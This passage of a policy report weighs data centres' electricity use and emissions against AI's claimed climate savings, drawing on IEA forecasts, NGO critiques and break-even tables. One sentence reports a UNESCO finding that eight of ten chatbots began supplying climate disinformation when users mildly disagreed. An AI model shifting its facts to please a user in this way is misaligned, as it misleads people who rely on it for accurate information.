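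The World Resources Institute instead wants "strong guardrails". It says data centres should run on clean energy, AI companies should have to disclose their full energy and water use and pay for their own grid upgrades, and communities should have a real say "from day one". These demands are close to Stiell's, but the institute wants disclosure to be mandatory and tells companies to pay, where the pledge refers to "appropriately allocating" the costs. It also sees the first stocktake, at COP32, as a chance to turn the pledge into something firmer, whereas McArdle seems to have given up on it.

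Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition that campaigns against misleading climate claims, objects above all to accepting AI's harms in return for hoped-for benefits. "We have hope in one hand and then harms in the other," its spokesman Philip Newell told Borenstein and McDermott. A report by the coalition found that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025. Newell also criticized chatbots as sources of climate information. In CAAD's *Big Tech “Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us”* (2026), he cites a UNESCO report in which eight out of ten models began to supply disinformation when a user mildly disagreed with the facts about climate change.

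CAAD, Beyond Fossil Fuels and several other groups had already commissioned an analysis of claims that AI helps the climate. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) sorted the most prominent claims by type of AI and by evidence. Only 26% of them cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Most were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, meaning narrow tools that do one task, such as classifying images. He attributes the growth in data centres to generative AI, the systems behind products like ChatGPT, and calls the mixing of the two a "bait-and-switch". He found no case in which a consumer generative system had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

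Stand.earth, one of the commissioning groups, overstated the result. Its *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* calls 74% of the claims "unproven" in the headline, but that is only the share that did not cite an academic paper. A company may have measured a saving in its own factories without publishing it in a journal. Joshi's distinction between types of AI is more useful. If most of the savings come from small, narrow tools, a government could limit the largest data centres and lose very little of the climate benefit. Supporters of expansion would reply that the breakthroughs they expect will come from the large models, and that evidence about today's tools cannot settle the point.

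### The argument for law

The best argument for binding rules is that a company that acts alone may fall behind, which is also the weakness in Stiell's appeal to boards. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) urges governments to take the lead in regulating the sector's growing energy use for that reason. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a law can assure Google that Microsoft and Meta will also wait for clean power, at least within one country.

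The same problem arises between countries. If one government makes data centres wait for clean power, a company can build in another country. The US administration's case rests on this worry, with China as the other country. This is the most serious objection to national rules. It is weaker for a market as large as the EU, which can set conditions for companies that sell there, wherever their servers are. It is also weaker against disclosure rules than against limits on construction, because publishing its electricity use is a small burden for a company.

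ECOS (2025), a report by an environmental group that works on technical standards, calls targets "without enforceable limits" weak and says they endanger the EU's climate and renewable energy goals for 2030. It describes efficiency as necessary but calls on governments to confront "digital overconsumption". This is a much bigger demand than clean power because governments would have to ask how much computing society needs, a question that neither the pledge nor Stiell's speech addresses.

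Campaigners also claim public support. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts* (2025) reports that most respondents wanted rules to limit the effects of new data centres on energy, water and the economy. The group has a stake in the result, and people tend to favour rules when the question does not mention their cost. But the finding is consistent with the local opposition that Stiell warned companies about, and Borenstein and McDermott report that a backlash against AI's footprint has also featured in US elections.

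### Calls to stop building

Some groups think rules will come too late unless construction pauses first. The European protesters wanted an immediate moratorium on large data centres. In the US, more than 230 organisations wrote to Congress in December 2025 asking for a national moratorium.

Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Energy Secretary at COP31* (2026), an appeal for supporters to write to the British minister Miatta Fahnbulleh, says governments must "put the brakes on new data centres" until they have clear plans and proper controls on the centres' growth, energy, water and environmental impact. Its reasons are mostly about who gets electricity. Data centres take up grid connections that other users need, and many run on fossil fuels, while hundreds of millions of people have no electricity and many families cannot afford to heat or cool their homes. The group wants homes, heating and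 essential public services to come first.

This argument holds even if every data centre runs on clean power. A grid can connect only a limited number of new users each year, and a wind farm that supplies a data centre is not replacing a coal plant. If heating and transport are switching to electricity at the same time, data centres compete with them for cables, transformers and turbines.

Joint demands published by EPIC, a US digital-rights group, call on governments to adopt either moratoria on new data centres or caps on data centres' energy demand, on the principle that "if AI infrastructure cannot grow sustainably, it must be limited". A moratorium would block new data centres however well designed they were, and would not affect those already running. Under a cap of, say, 20 TWh a year, companies could double their computing by halving the electricity each calculation needs. A cap would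 reward efficiency while limiting total energy use, which comes close to what Stiell asked for. It would not control emissions by itself, since those also depend on the source of the power.

In their core demand on power, the Green Web Foundation and its Brazilian partners say that data centres must use only new and additional renewable energy, and that nobody should burn fossil fuels at any point in the technology supply chain. The demand does not use the word "moratorium", but it could have nearly the same effect. Chip factories, steel mills and cargo ships could not meet that standard today, so a government that enforced it literally would halt almost all data centre construction.

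The main argument against a halt is that it may move data centres without reducing their number. A project that Ireland turns away might go to a country with a cleaner grid, such as Norway, or to one that burns much more coal. A pause also delays any benefits AI brings to medicine, science and the climate, although the size of the delay depends on the length of the pause. Supporters of a pause could answer that a short one does little harm, and that governments have far more influence over a data centre before it opens than afterwards.

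### The ITU's answer

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, gave the closest thing to a reply from the pledge's side. "Eighty is not a limit," he told AFP, referring to the number of endorsements at that point. "I think it's about creating momentum." The ITU also described the launch as the start of a broader process, in which endorsers will identify where they need more guidance and use the agency's new international guidelines for measuring AI's environmental footprint.

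Lamanauskas's point about numbers is a fair answer to anyone who judges the pledge by its first signatories. Voluntary agreements often start small, and this one stays open for a year. Common methods of measurement would also be useful to a government that later wanted to pass a law. But McArdle objected to the pledge's content, and more signatures would not add a date to the text. They would let more companies claim green credentials, so on her view the pledge could do more harm as it grew. Growth also would not provide the community involvement and the safeguards for water and air that the World Resources Institute found missing.

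The ITU and the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit, already publish a report that tracks the emissions, energy use and climate targets of 200 large technology companies, as The Standard's *AI boom is testing tech firms climate pledges* (2026) describes. The ITU could help with accountability by marking in that report which companies have signed the pledge and showing how their emissions changed. The data would be too old at first, because the 2026 edition uses figures from 2024. With the same delay, figures published in time for COP32 would cover 2025, the year before the pledge existed.

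### Where the four positions part

The UN, the pledge's backers, the supporters of rapid expansion and the supporters of binding rules disagree about several questions that evidence could settle. They differ on how much carbon data centres add, how quickly that is growing, how much AI will save and when, and whether the savings depend on the large models that drive construction. The UN's leaders think renewables can power the growth, while Washington thinks it needs gas, coal and nuclear power. EPIC's joint demands reject nuclear power as "largely a dangerous distraction", partly because small reactors will take so long to arrive. Other open questions are who will pay for new power lines, whether poorer countries will get useful tools from the boom, whether companies keep voluntary promises, and whether limits in one country move the servers to another.

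Better data would not end the dispute, though. Suppose everyone agreed that AI will avoid two tonnes of CO2 in the 2030s for every tonne it causes now. The industry would have won its argument about the climate, but Stiell could still object to more pollution and higher bills today, and so could a town whose river was running low. If the savings came to nothing, the US administration would still have no reason to change course, because it argues for AI on the grounds of wealth and military strength.

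These are disagreements about values. People differ on how much present harm a future benefit can justify, whether beating China is worth extra emissions, and whether a data centre may take a grid connection ahead of a hospital or a housing estate. They also differ on whether a site's neighbours should be able to refuse it or only comment. Since much of the evidence will not be available for years, they have to decide who bears the burden of proof until then. The US administration and much of the industry would build until someone shows the harm is too great, while Friends of the Earth would hold off until governments show they have the harm under control.

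## How much electricity and carbon data centres add

Among the disputed questions that evidence could settle, the size of the industry's present footprint has the best data, though much of it is indirect. Most public figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and advises its 32 member countries. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the source of the Antalya pledge's one statistic, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. That was 17% more than the 415 TWh or so they used in 2024. Total electricity demand grew by 3% over the same period, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

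The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to an IEA figure in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Data centres therefore used about 1.7% of the total, and their 70 TWh increase was roughly a twelfth of that year's growth in global electricity use.

AFP's report on the Antalya launch, published by eNCA, cited UN researchers as saying that data centres used more electricity in 2025 than all but ten countries, and could pass all but five by 2030. The 2025 claim is consistent with the IEA's total of 485 TWh. Eight countries clearly use more than that in a year: China, the United States, India, Russia, Japan, Brazil, Canada and South Korea. Germany and France use about as much, and whether they exceed it depends on the year and on whether the count includes electricity lost in the grid. Data centres would therefore rank between ninth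 and eleventh. The forecast is also plausible, because at 950 TWh, the IEA's central figure for 2030, data centres would probably pass Brazil and come close to Japan. But the comparison sounds more alarming than 1.7% mainly because a few very large countries use most of the world's electricity. It also covers all data centres, not just those that run AI.

### How much of it is AI

Most of the electricity data centres use goes to services other than AI, such as email, banking, shopping, video streaming and company software. The IEA therefore separates AI-focused data centres, which have many servers with chips designed for training and running AI models, from conventional ones. Electricity use at the AI-focused centres rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple, to about 465 TWh, by 2030.

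The electricity use of AI-focused centres in 2025 can be estimated from these forecasts. Conventional data centres account for the other 485 TWh in 2030, and *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides for the agency (Kauf, 2026), projects that their use will have grown by 40% since 2025. That implies they used about 345 TWh in 2025, which leaves some 140 TWh for AI-focused centres, or a little under 30% of the total. If AI-focused centres' use grew by half during the year, it accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase in data centres' electricity use.

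The 140 TWh figure only approximates AI's electricity use, because the IEA classifies whole buildings rather than the tasks they run. A conventional data centre can run an AI model, and a company can use AI chips for other work. No better global breakdown is available.

Press reports often confuse AI's electricity use with that of all data centres. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* attributes a 3% share of world electricity to "AI data centres", but the IEA forecasts that share for all data centres. St. John cited a UN projection that AI's energy use will double in four years, which is also closer to the IEA's forecast for the whole sector than to its forecast for AI. The difference matters for Stiell's condition that overall emissions must fall. If AI-focused use more than triples instead of doubling, the carbon per unit of electricity must fall by more than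 two-thirds, not half, to keep emissions from that use level.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. Although the leading builders of data centres have announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026, to $715 billion, this total is almost the same as in the agency's first study of AI and energy, in April 2025. The agency says this is because factories and grid operators can't keep up with the spending. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five, while in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. A newer shortage, of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, could last until at least late 2027. Analysts think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then.

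The forecast already allows for spending on the scale the companies plan. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, so $715 billion spent entirely on such centres would buy 14 to 18 GW of capacity. In the Base Case, the industry adds around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030.

On 19 November 2026, three days after Stiell's speech, the agency published a slightly higher figure in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The 50 TWh increase is small compared with the uncertainty in these figures.

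That uncertainty grows quickly after 2030. The IEA's 2025 study set out four cases, which the agency still uses:

| Case | What it assumes | Electricity use in 2035, as estimated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | AI spreads faster and suppliers clear the bottlenecks | about 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Present trends in AI, investment and supply continue | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Demand for AI matches the Base Case, but models and equipment use less power | about 970 TWh |
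| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly, profits disappoint and local constraints delay construction | about 700 TWh |

The Lift-Off total would be about 4.4% of world electricity demand. In 2026, because of the shortages, the IEA moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years, but it saw a chance of faster growth after 2030 as new factories open. A range of 700 to 1,700 TWh is too wide to plan a power system around. Any single number for 2035 comes from one case, and readers need to know which one to interpret it.

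### How analysts estimate the electricity

The IEA estimates data centres' electricity use from server shipments, because no one measures the use of all the world's data centres directly. It relies on market research on how many servers manufacturers have made and how many they expect to make over the next five years. The number of AI chips affects the estimate most because they use so much power.

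To estimate annual electricity use, analysts multiply the power that the servers could draw at full load by the fraction they draw on average and by the hours in a year. They then account for cooling and other overheads by multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computers alone. The best large data centres have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7.

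Small differences in these assumptions can change an estimate substantially. Suppose a group of servers could draw 1,000 MW at full power. If they average 60% of that in a building with a PUE of 1.2, the building uses 6.3 TWh a year. If they average 80% and the PUE is 1.5, it uses 10.5 TWh, which is two-thirds more for the same number of chips.

Some of the other methods produce much larger errors. Forecasts that add up every planned project, for example, will be far too high. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting for a grid connection grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. About three-quarters of the customers in the queue were data centres when the count began. Developers will never build much of what is in the queue, and those who do build often reserve a bigger connection than they need at first and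 add servers gradually.

Companies' own reports would be a better guide to data centres' electricity use if they were complete. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, only about a quarter of the world total for data centres. Even that figure is partly an estimate, because the agency had to derive the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from figures on their water demand. Such gaps are a strong argument for the disclosure that Stiell and Guterres want.

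The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the 2025 study, describes "substantial uncertainty" about both the current and future electricity consumption of data centres. The 485 TWh figure is a careful estimate based on good industry data rather than a measurement.

### From electricity to carbon

AFP reported the same IEA power mix that St. John cited, with coal at 30% and gas at 26%, but did not say which year it describes. In April 2025, the IEA had already put coal's share at about 30%, according to an earlier AFP report in The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The figures therefore most likely describe 2024, before the 17% jump in demand.

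The same report put data centres' emissions at 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Dividing that by the 415 TWh they used in 2024 gives an average of about 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour across their electricity mix. American power plants averaged about 1.05 tonnes per megawatt-hour for coal and 0.44 for gas in 2023, based on US Energy Information Administration figures.

These factors can be used to estimate a single large site's emissions. A data centre that draws up to 1,000 MW, including cooling, uses 7.0 TWh of electricity a year if it runs at 80% of that maximum throughout.

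| Power supply | Tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.05 | 7.4 million tonnes |
| Gas | 0.44 | 3.1 million tonnes |
| Average data-centre mix | 0.43 | 3.0 million tonnes |

Gas and the average mix emit almost the same amount, because the coal in the mix roughly offsets the renewables and nuclear power. An efficient new gas plant, at 0.4 tonnes, would do slightly better than the average. A gas-powered data centre would add about three million tonnes a year, though a developer could fairly say that it is no dirtier than a typical one today.

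Average emissions figures may also understate the carbon a new data centre adds. Wind and solar farms already produce nearly all they can, and most nuclear plants run close to full power, so when a large new customer connects, the plants with room to produce more are often gas or coal. Over several years, the extra demand also prompts power companies to build new plants, and the added emissions then depend on what they build.

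Data centres' 180 million tonnes was about 0.4% of the 41.6 billion tonnes of CO2 that humans emitted in 2024. If AI-focused data centres used 140 TWh in 2025 and had the average electricity mix, they emitted about 60 million tonnes, or roughly 0.15% of the world's CO2, which is too little to make AI a major cause of global warming at present.

In 2025 the IEA expected data centres to emit 300 million tonnes by 2035. Its 2026 report raised this to around 350 million, double the present level and about 2% of the power sector's emissions. In the same projections, data centres' electricity use doubles by 2030 and keeps growing, so the IEA expects their power to become cleaner, but not fast enough to offset the growth, which means Stiell's condition would not be met.

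Evans reports that the world's CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, and that the planet is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. If world emissions do start to decline, the 170 million tonnes a year that the data centre industry adds by 2035 will cancel out a small part of what others have cut. The industry would argue that AI will help reduce emissions.

These totals cover only the electricity that data centres use. They leave out AI that runs in cars, robots and phones, and the emissions from making chips, steel and concrete, which help explain why some companies' reported emissions have risen steeply. They also leave out the extra energy people will use for other things if AI makes economies grow faster. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could exceed the data centres' own use.

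### Why cheaper queries have not reduced the total

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, had been falling about 13-fold a year. Electricity is only part of that cost, which also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. But the electricity needed for each task has fallen too, by tenfold a year or more according to the IEA. Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). OpenAI gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query.

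Ordinary chatbot questions hardly matter at that level. The agency considered a hypothetical ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and allowed a generous 1 Wh for each. They would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now.

Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, partly because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. When this effect is so strong that greater efficiency raises total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

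But more users cannot explain the whole increase. The major AI companies reported about three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. If three times as many people had asked the same simple questions, and each question had needed a tenth of the electricity it did before, total use would have fallen. Either people were using AI for much heavier work, or the companies were using the capacity for something else, such as training new models.

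More demanding tasks are certainly part of it. Some models now "reason" by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Others act as agents, carrying out tasks with many steps and calling on other software. The IEA compared how much electricity AI chips use when the same mid-sized model does different jobs. Generating simple text used about 0.05 Wh. A moderate agent task with reasoning, which called the model four to six times, used about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much. Generating video can also use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a text query.

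If 1% of the ten billion daily queries became agent tasks at 50 Wh each and the rest stayed at 0.05 Wh, the 1% would use about ten times as much electricity as the other 99% combined. If all ten billion became agent tasks, they would use more than 180 TWh a year, which exceeds the estimated use of all AI-focused data centres in 2025. These are rough figures for one model, and they will fall as chips and software improve.

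Agents also remove the limit that people's reading time places on demand. Kauf calculates that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. A chatbot's output is worth little if nobody has time to read it. An agent can check software or search databases overnight, and its owner may look only at the result.

Nobody outside the companies knows how the electricity divides among these uses. The IEA believes that running models now takes much more energy than training them, but says text queries can account for only a small fraction of the capacity the companies are building. No company that has published per-query figures has said how much of its planned capacity is for training, video or agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies are responding to existing demand or anticipating demand that may never arrive.

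In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, data centres use about a fifth less electricity in 2035 than in the Base Case. But they would still use twice as much as in 2025, so the growth Stiell warned about would outweigh the savings.

### A small world share and heavy local loads

Data centres cluster near customers, fast networks and reliable power. They use 1.7% of the world's electricity, but as much as 20% to 30% in some states and metropolitan areas. The United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity. Northern Virginia has the world's most important cluster, and nearly all the new projects planned there are in or next to it.

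Around 65% of the data centre capacity under construction worldwide is in existing clusters, and some of the rest will form new ones, so new sites are doing little to spread out electricity demand. In the United States, 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf.

The growth is just as uneven. Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the expected increase in world electricity demand to 2030, but almost half in the United States, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia, according to the IEA. One industry can create a need for new power stations and lines in a country where demand had barely changed for years.

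Both sides of the dispute can therefore quote a correct number that suits them. The world total is what matters for the climate, since a tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever it comes from, but it's almost irrelevant to a grid operator or a household near a data centre. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion, so concern about local effects may restrain the industry more than concern about the global total.

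The government of Alberta, Canada, set out to attract data centres, and developers asked to connect 16 GW of them, more than the province's peak demand. In response, the grid operator set a temporary limit of 1.2 GW to keep the electricity supply reliable, not to reduce carbon emissions.

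## Whether AI saves more emissions than it causes

The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035. Supporters of rapid expansion say AI will save several times as much elsewhere, and two prominent studies, one of them by the IEA, include figures that support this. But both studies estimate what AI could save if people used it widely and well, without predicting that they will.

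### How AI cuts emissions

Most of the savings come from better predictions. Grid operators have to match supply to demand minute by minute, and if they don't know how hard the wind will blow tomorrow, they keep gas or coal plants running in reserve. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model to predict the output of 700 megawatts of American wind farms 36 hours ahead. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites a resulting 20% rise in the wind power's economic value. That figure measures money rather than extra electricity or avoided emissions. The CO2 saved depends on which reserve plants the operators could then switch off.

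In buildings and factories, a model can continuously adjust equipment to use less energy. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported live trials in 2022 in which AI controlled the cooling systems of two commercial sites. Energy use was about 9% lower at one and 13% lower at the other than with the usual controls. The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a similar saving, around 10%, for better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Gains in heavy industry can be smaller. In cement production, a better fuel mix improves energy efficiency by just over 2%.

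AI can also find leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas, which warms the planet about 80 times as much as CO2, tonne for tonne, over 20 years. The UN Environment Programme runs a model that scans satellite images for methane plumes. In six months it made 457 detections in 22 countries, and officials used 62 of them to notify governments and companies. Notifications reduce emissions only if someone repairs the leak, but repairs can be cheap because the operator can sell the gas it saves.

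Materials design is the furthest from a measured saving. DeepMind's GNoME tool predicted more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might make better batteries or solar cells. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them by the time DeepMind published the work in 2023, which suggests the predictions are good. But a new crystal cuts no emissions until a manufacturer can produce it cheaply and put it in a product, which usually takes years. Investors have also been cautious. According to RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to companies focused on AI.

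Of these examples, only the building trials measured an energy saving directly.

### Small models and large ones

All four examples use specialised models that do one job and need little computing power. Google, for instance, has a tool that estimates from aerial images how much solar power a roof could produce. Google says running it caused about 1,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2024, which is very little for a service used across a country. The large general models behind chatbots and agents need more computing power. Joshi cites scenarios from the engineering company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

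Joshi's *The AI Climate Hoax* examined 154 claims from eight sources about AI cutting emissions, and classed 150 of them as being about traditional AI. The other four came from a 2023 Microsoft publication. One of these concerned an assistant that helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is hardly a climate measure. David Rolnick, who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, says we can have the helpful kind of AI without the energy-hungry kind.

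The count depends partly on Joshi's definitions. He classed generative models trained for a narrow purpose as traditional, including a chatbot trained only on climate science reports, along with 17 claims whose type was unclear. Without those 17, the traditional group would still have 133 of the 154 claims, or 86%, so the result is fairly robust. A bigger problem is that the sources date from 2023 to 2025, and companies have since started using far more capable models and agents.

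Large models might help with the paperwork that delays clean power. The IEA (2025) describes an American project to train AI tools on more than 28,000 documents from nearly 3,000 environmental reviews, so that developers and regulators can handle permits faster. Faster permits would help gas plants as much as wind farms. Engineers can also use large models to write the software for small ones, which makes the two kinds of AI harder to separate.

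### The IEA's estimate

In April 2025 the IEA published a Widespread Adoption Case, in which industry, transport and buildings around the world take up existing AI tools. This would save 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, not counting savings from any breakthrough discoveries. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as putting the saving at "around 5% of energy-related emissions".

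The estimated total consists of many modest improvements. In road freight, AI that coaches drivers saves 2% to 10% of fuel and autonomous trucks save 10% to 20%, according to Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the study. Together with other measures, these could cut freight's energy use by more than 1.5 exajoules (about 420 TWh), or about 4%, by 2035. Better control of heating and cooling in buildings could save another 300 TWh of electricity a year, Evans reports. If the freight fuel is diesel and the electricity emits 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, the two savings come to about 240 million tonnes, a sixth of the total. To achieve the rest, a vast number of factories, vehicle fleets and building owners would have to install the technology and keep it working.

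The IEA separately estimates that AI would prevent 850 million tonnes of CO2 a year if it helped coal and gas plants get 6% to 8% more electricity from each unit of fuel. But it also says AI-guided maintenance could keep all kinds of power plants running for four more years, which would postpone the retirement of 435 GW of capacity by 2035, including 170 GW of coal.

The agency treats the longer lives as a cost saving and says they could avoid locking in new plants for decades. That is true if the alternative is a new coal plant. But if wind, solar or nuclear power would have replaced the old coal plants, keeping them open would cancel nearly all of the 850 million tonnes. At half their full output and 1.05 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 170 GW of coal plants emit about 780 million tonnes a year. The extension would also keep 170 GW of wind and solar power running, although these produce less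 electricity per gigawatt.

The Widespread Adoption Case describes what AI could achieve. The IEA warns that "there is currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these tools and that their effect in 2035 could be marginal. For example, the agency surveyed electricity grid operators in 13 countries and found that nearly 70% used AI to plan maintenance, but only 23% used it in real-time operations, where it could do the most good. The operators' caution is reasonable because AI systems sometimes produce results that violate a grid's physical limits, and regulators expect written reasons for operators' decisions, which current systems cannot reliably supply.

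The agency's 2026 update gives the potential savings as energy, at more than 13 EJ by 2035, or about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. Saving that much energy would avoid about 950 million tonnes of CO2 if it were all oil, or about 1,550 million if it were all electricity at today's carbon intensity. The earlier figure of 1,400 million tonnes falls within this range, so the update gives no clear reason to raise or lower it.

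Uptake is still slow. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that less than half of the world's energy demand is in places with policies to promote AI in the energy sector. In a survey for the IEA's 2026 update, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle.

### The estimate by Stern and colleagues

Nicholas Stern, the economist whose work reassured Al Gore, and his co-authors at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq estimate that AI could save much more, between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035 in three sectors. CO2-equivalent converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

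| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get up to 20% more electricity from the same wind and solar capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Help alternative proteins win 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Make shared rides more popular and electric vehicles cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |

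For food and electric vehicles, Stern and colleagues use a product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility to estimate how fast it will spread. They grade each quality on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green, turn the grades into a score, and read the market share off an S-shaped curve based on how earlier technologies spread. They then judge how far AI would improve the grades by 2035. The curve has some basis in history, but the estimated effect of AI comes from these judgements, and another team could reasonably choose different grades.

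More than half of the top estimate, 3.0 billion tonnes, depends on food. To reach that figure, AI would have to find proteins with better taste and texture and make them as cheap as meat and dairy in every category. Up to half of the market would then have to switch in about a decade. This is possible, but it's an ambitious assumption for a climate budget.

The power figure also looks high. Better forecasts mainly let a grid use electricity that it would otherwise waste. If all of a 20% gain came from reducing this waste, wind and solar farms would have to be wasting a sixth of their possible output without AI. Some grids do waste that much at times, but batteries and new power lines would also recover it. AI might also get a little more power from each turbine, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

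The IEA's figure provides little independent support for Stern and colleagues' estimate, because the two mostly cover different things. The IEA's 1,400 million tonnes include no savings from food, and it counts power stations separately. Cars are the main overlap, and the IEA is more worried about them. Stern and colleagues expect AI to encourage people to share vehicles and drive less in total, while the IEA warns that autonomous cars could draw passengers away from public transport.

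Stern and colleagues are cautious in estimating emissions from data centres. Their range is 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, and even the low end is above the IEA's central projection. They also subtract nothing for contracts to buy clean power. Their conclusion that the savings exceed these emissions therefore doesn't rest on understating them.

They also calculate that AI would close 36% of the gap between the three sectors' expected emissions and the much lower target set by an ambitious climate path. Joshi misdescribes this as a 36% net reduction in measured global emissions.

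Like the IEA, Stern and colleagues estimate potential savings. According to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, those savings depend on people applying AI effectively in the areas that matter. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025), which gives the same range for data centres, adds that the savings are "likely substantial underestimates" because they cover only part of the economy. That argument would be more persuasive if the study had also counted the ways AI might raise emissions. Stern and colleagues leave out AI's effect on emission-intensive activities, and they do not publish their data, which Systemiq holds.

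### How the claims are sourced

Google had said that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, and was still using the figure in April 2025 in a policy document aimed at the EU. Joshi traced this statistic, one of the industry's best known, to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. Stern and colleagues are much more hopeful about AI than Joshi, but they are also wary of such estimates. They point out that the Google–BCG study and a similar one by Microsoft and PwC lack peer review and full details of their methods, and that companies selling AI took part in both.

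Google's claim for its solar tool has a different fault, which is that it counts the entire saving from the solar panels. The company estimated that the tool helped its partners to avoid six million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times what the tool itself caused. But many of those households would have bought panels anyway, after an installer had measured their roofs in person. Google is careful to say that the tool would "help enable partners" to achieve the reductions, and its footnotes explain the calculation, but the 6,000-fold comparison is misleading on its own.

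Some of the sources in the IEA's report are also weak, although it cites many academic papers. The source for its statement that AI can prevent up to half of the material waste in construction is the website of a company that sells cost estimates. Its source for the statement that AI cut fuel use across the cruise company Carnival's fleet by 5% is a maritime website with no named authors. Staff of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies reviewed drafts of the report, as did university researchers. The agency states that the work reflects its own secretariat's views.

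Joshi goes too far when he concludes that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis". He checked the examples and references in each document but didn't test the modelling behind the global totals, and he acknowledges that some examples rest on measured reductions. His evidence is a good reason to distrust the companies' totals, but it cannot show that the true saving is smaller than the data centres' emissions.

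### The break-even sum

The net effect of AI is the emissions it helps avoid minus the emissions it causes. Dividing data centres' emissions by the potential saving gives the break-even point, which is the share of that saving people must achieve before AI starts to help the climate.

The IEA projected in 2025 that data centres would emit 300 million tonnes in 2035, according to The Star, or 500 million if AI is adopted rapidly, according to RiEnergia. The table also includes the agency's newer central figure of 350 million and a pessimistic combination from Stern and colleagues.

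| Source of the figures | Data centres' emissions, million tonnes | Potential saving, million tonnes | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA central projection, 2025 | 300 | 1,400 | 21% |
| IEA central projection, 2026 | 350 | 1,400 | 25% |
| IEA rapid adoption, 2025 | 500 | 1,400 | 36% |
| Stern and colleagues, highest emissions and lowest saving | 1,600 | 3,200 | 50% |

A quarter is the best current estimate of the break-even threshold, but it treats all data centres as AI and so includes emissions from email and video streaming. AI-focused centres account for about half of the data-centre electricity use that the IEA forecasts for 2030. If they account for the same share of the 350 million tonnes, AI would break even at roughly 12%. Including emissions from making chips and buildings, which the 350 million tonnes leave out, would raise the threshold again.

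The calculation also covers only one year. Most of the savings would come gradually as companies adopt the tools, so AI could save as much CO2 as it emits in 2035 and still have added to the total in the atmosphere by then.

### What the sum leaves out

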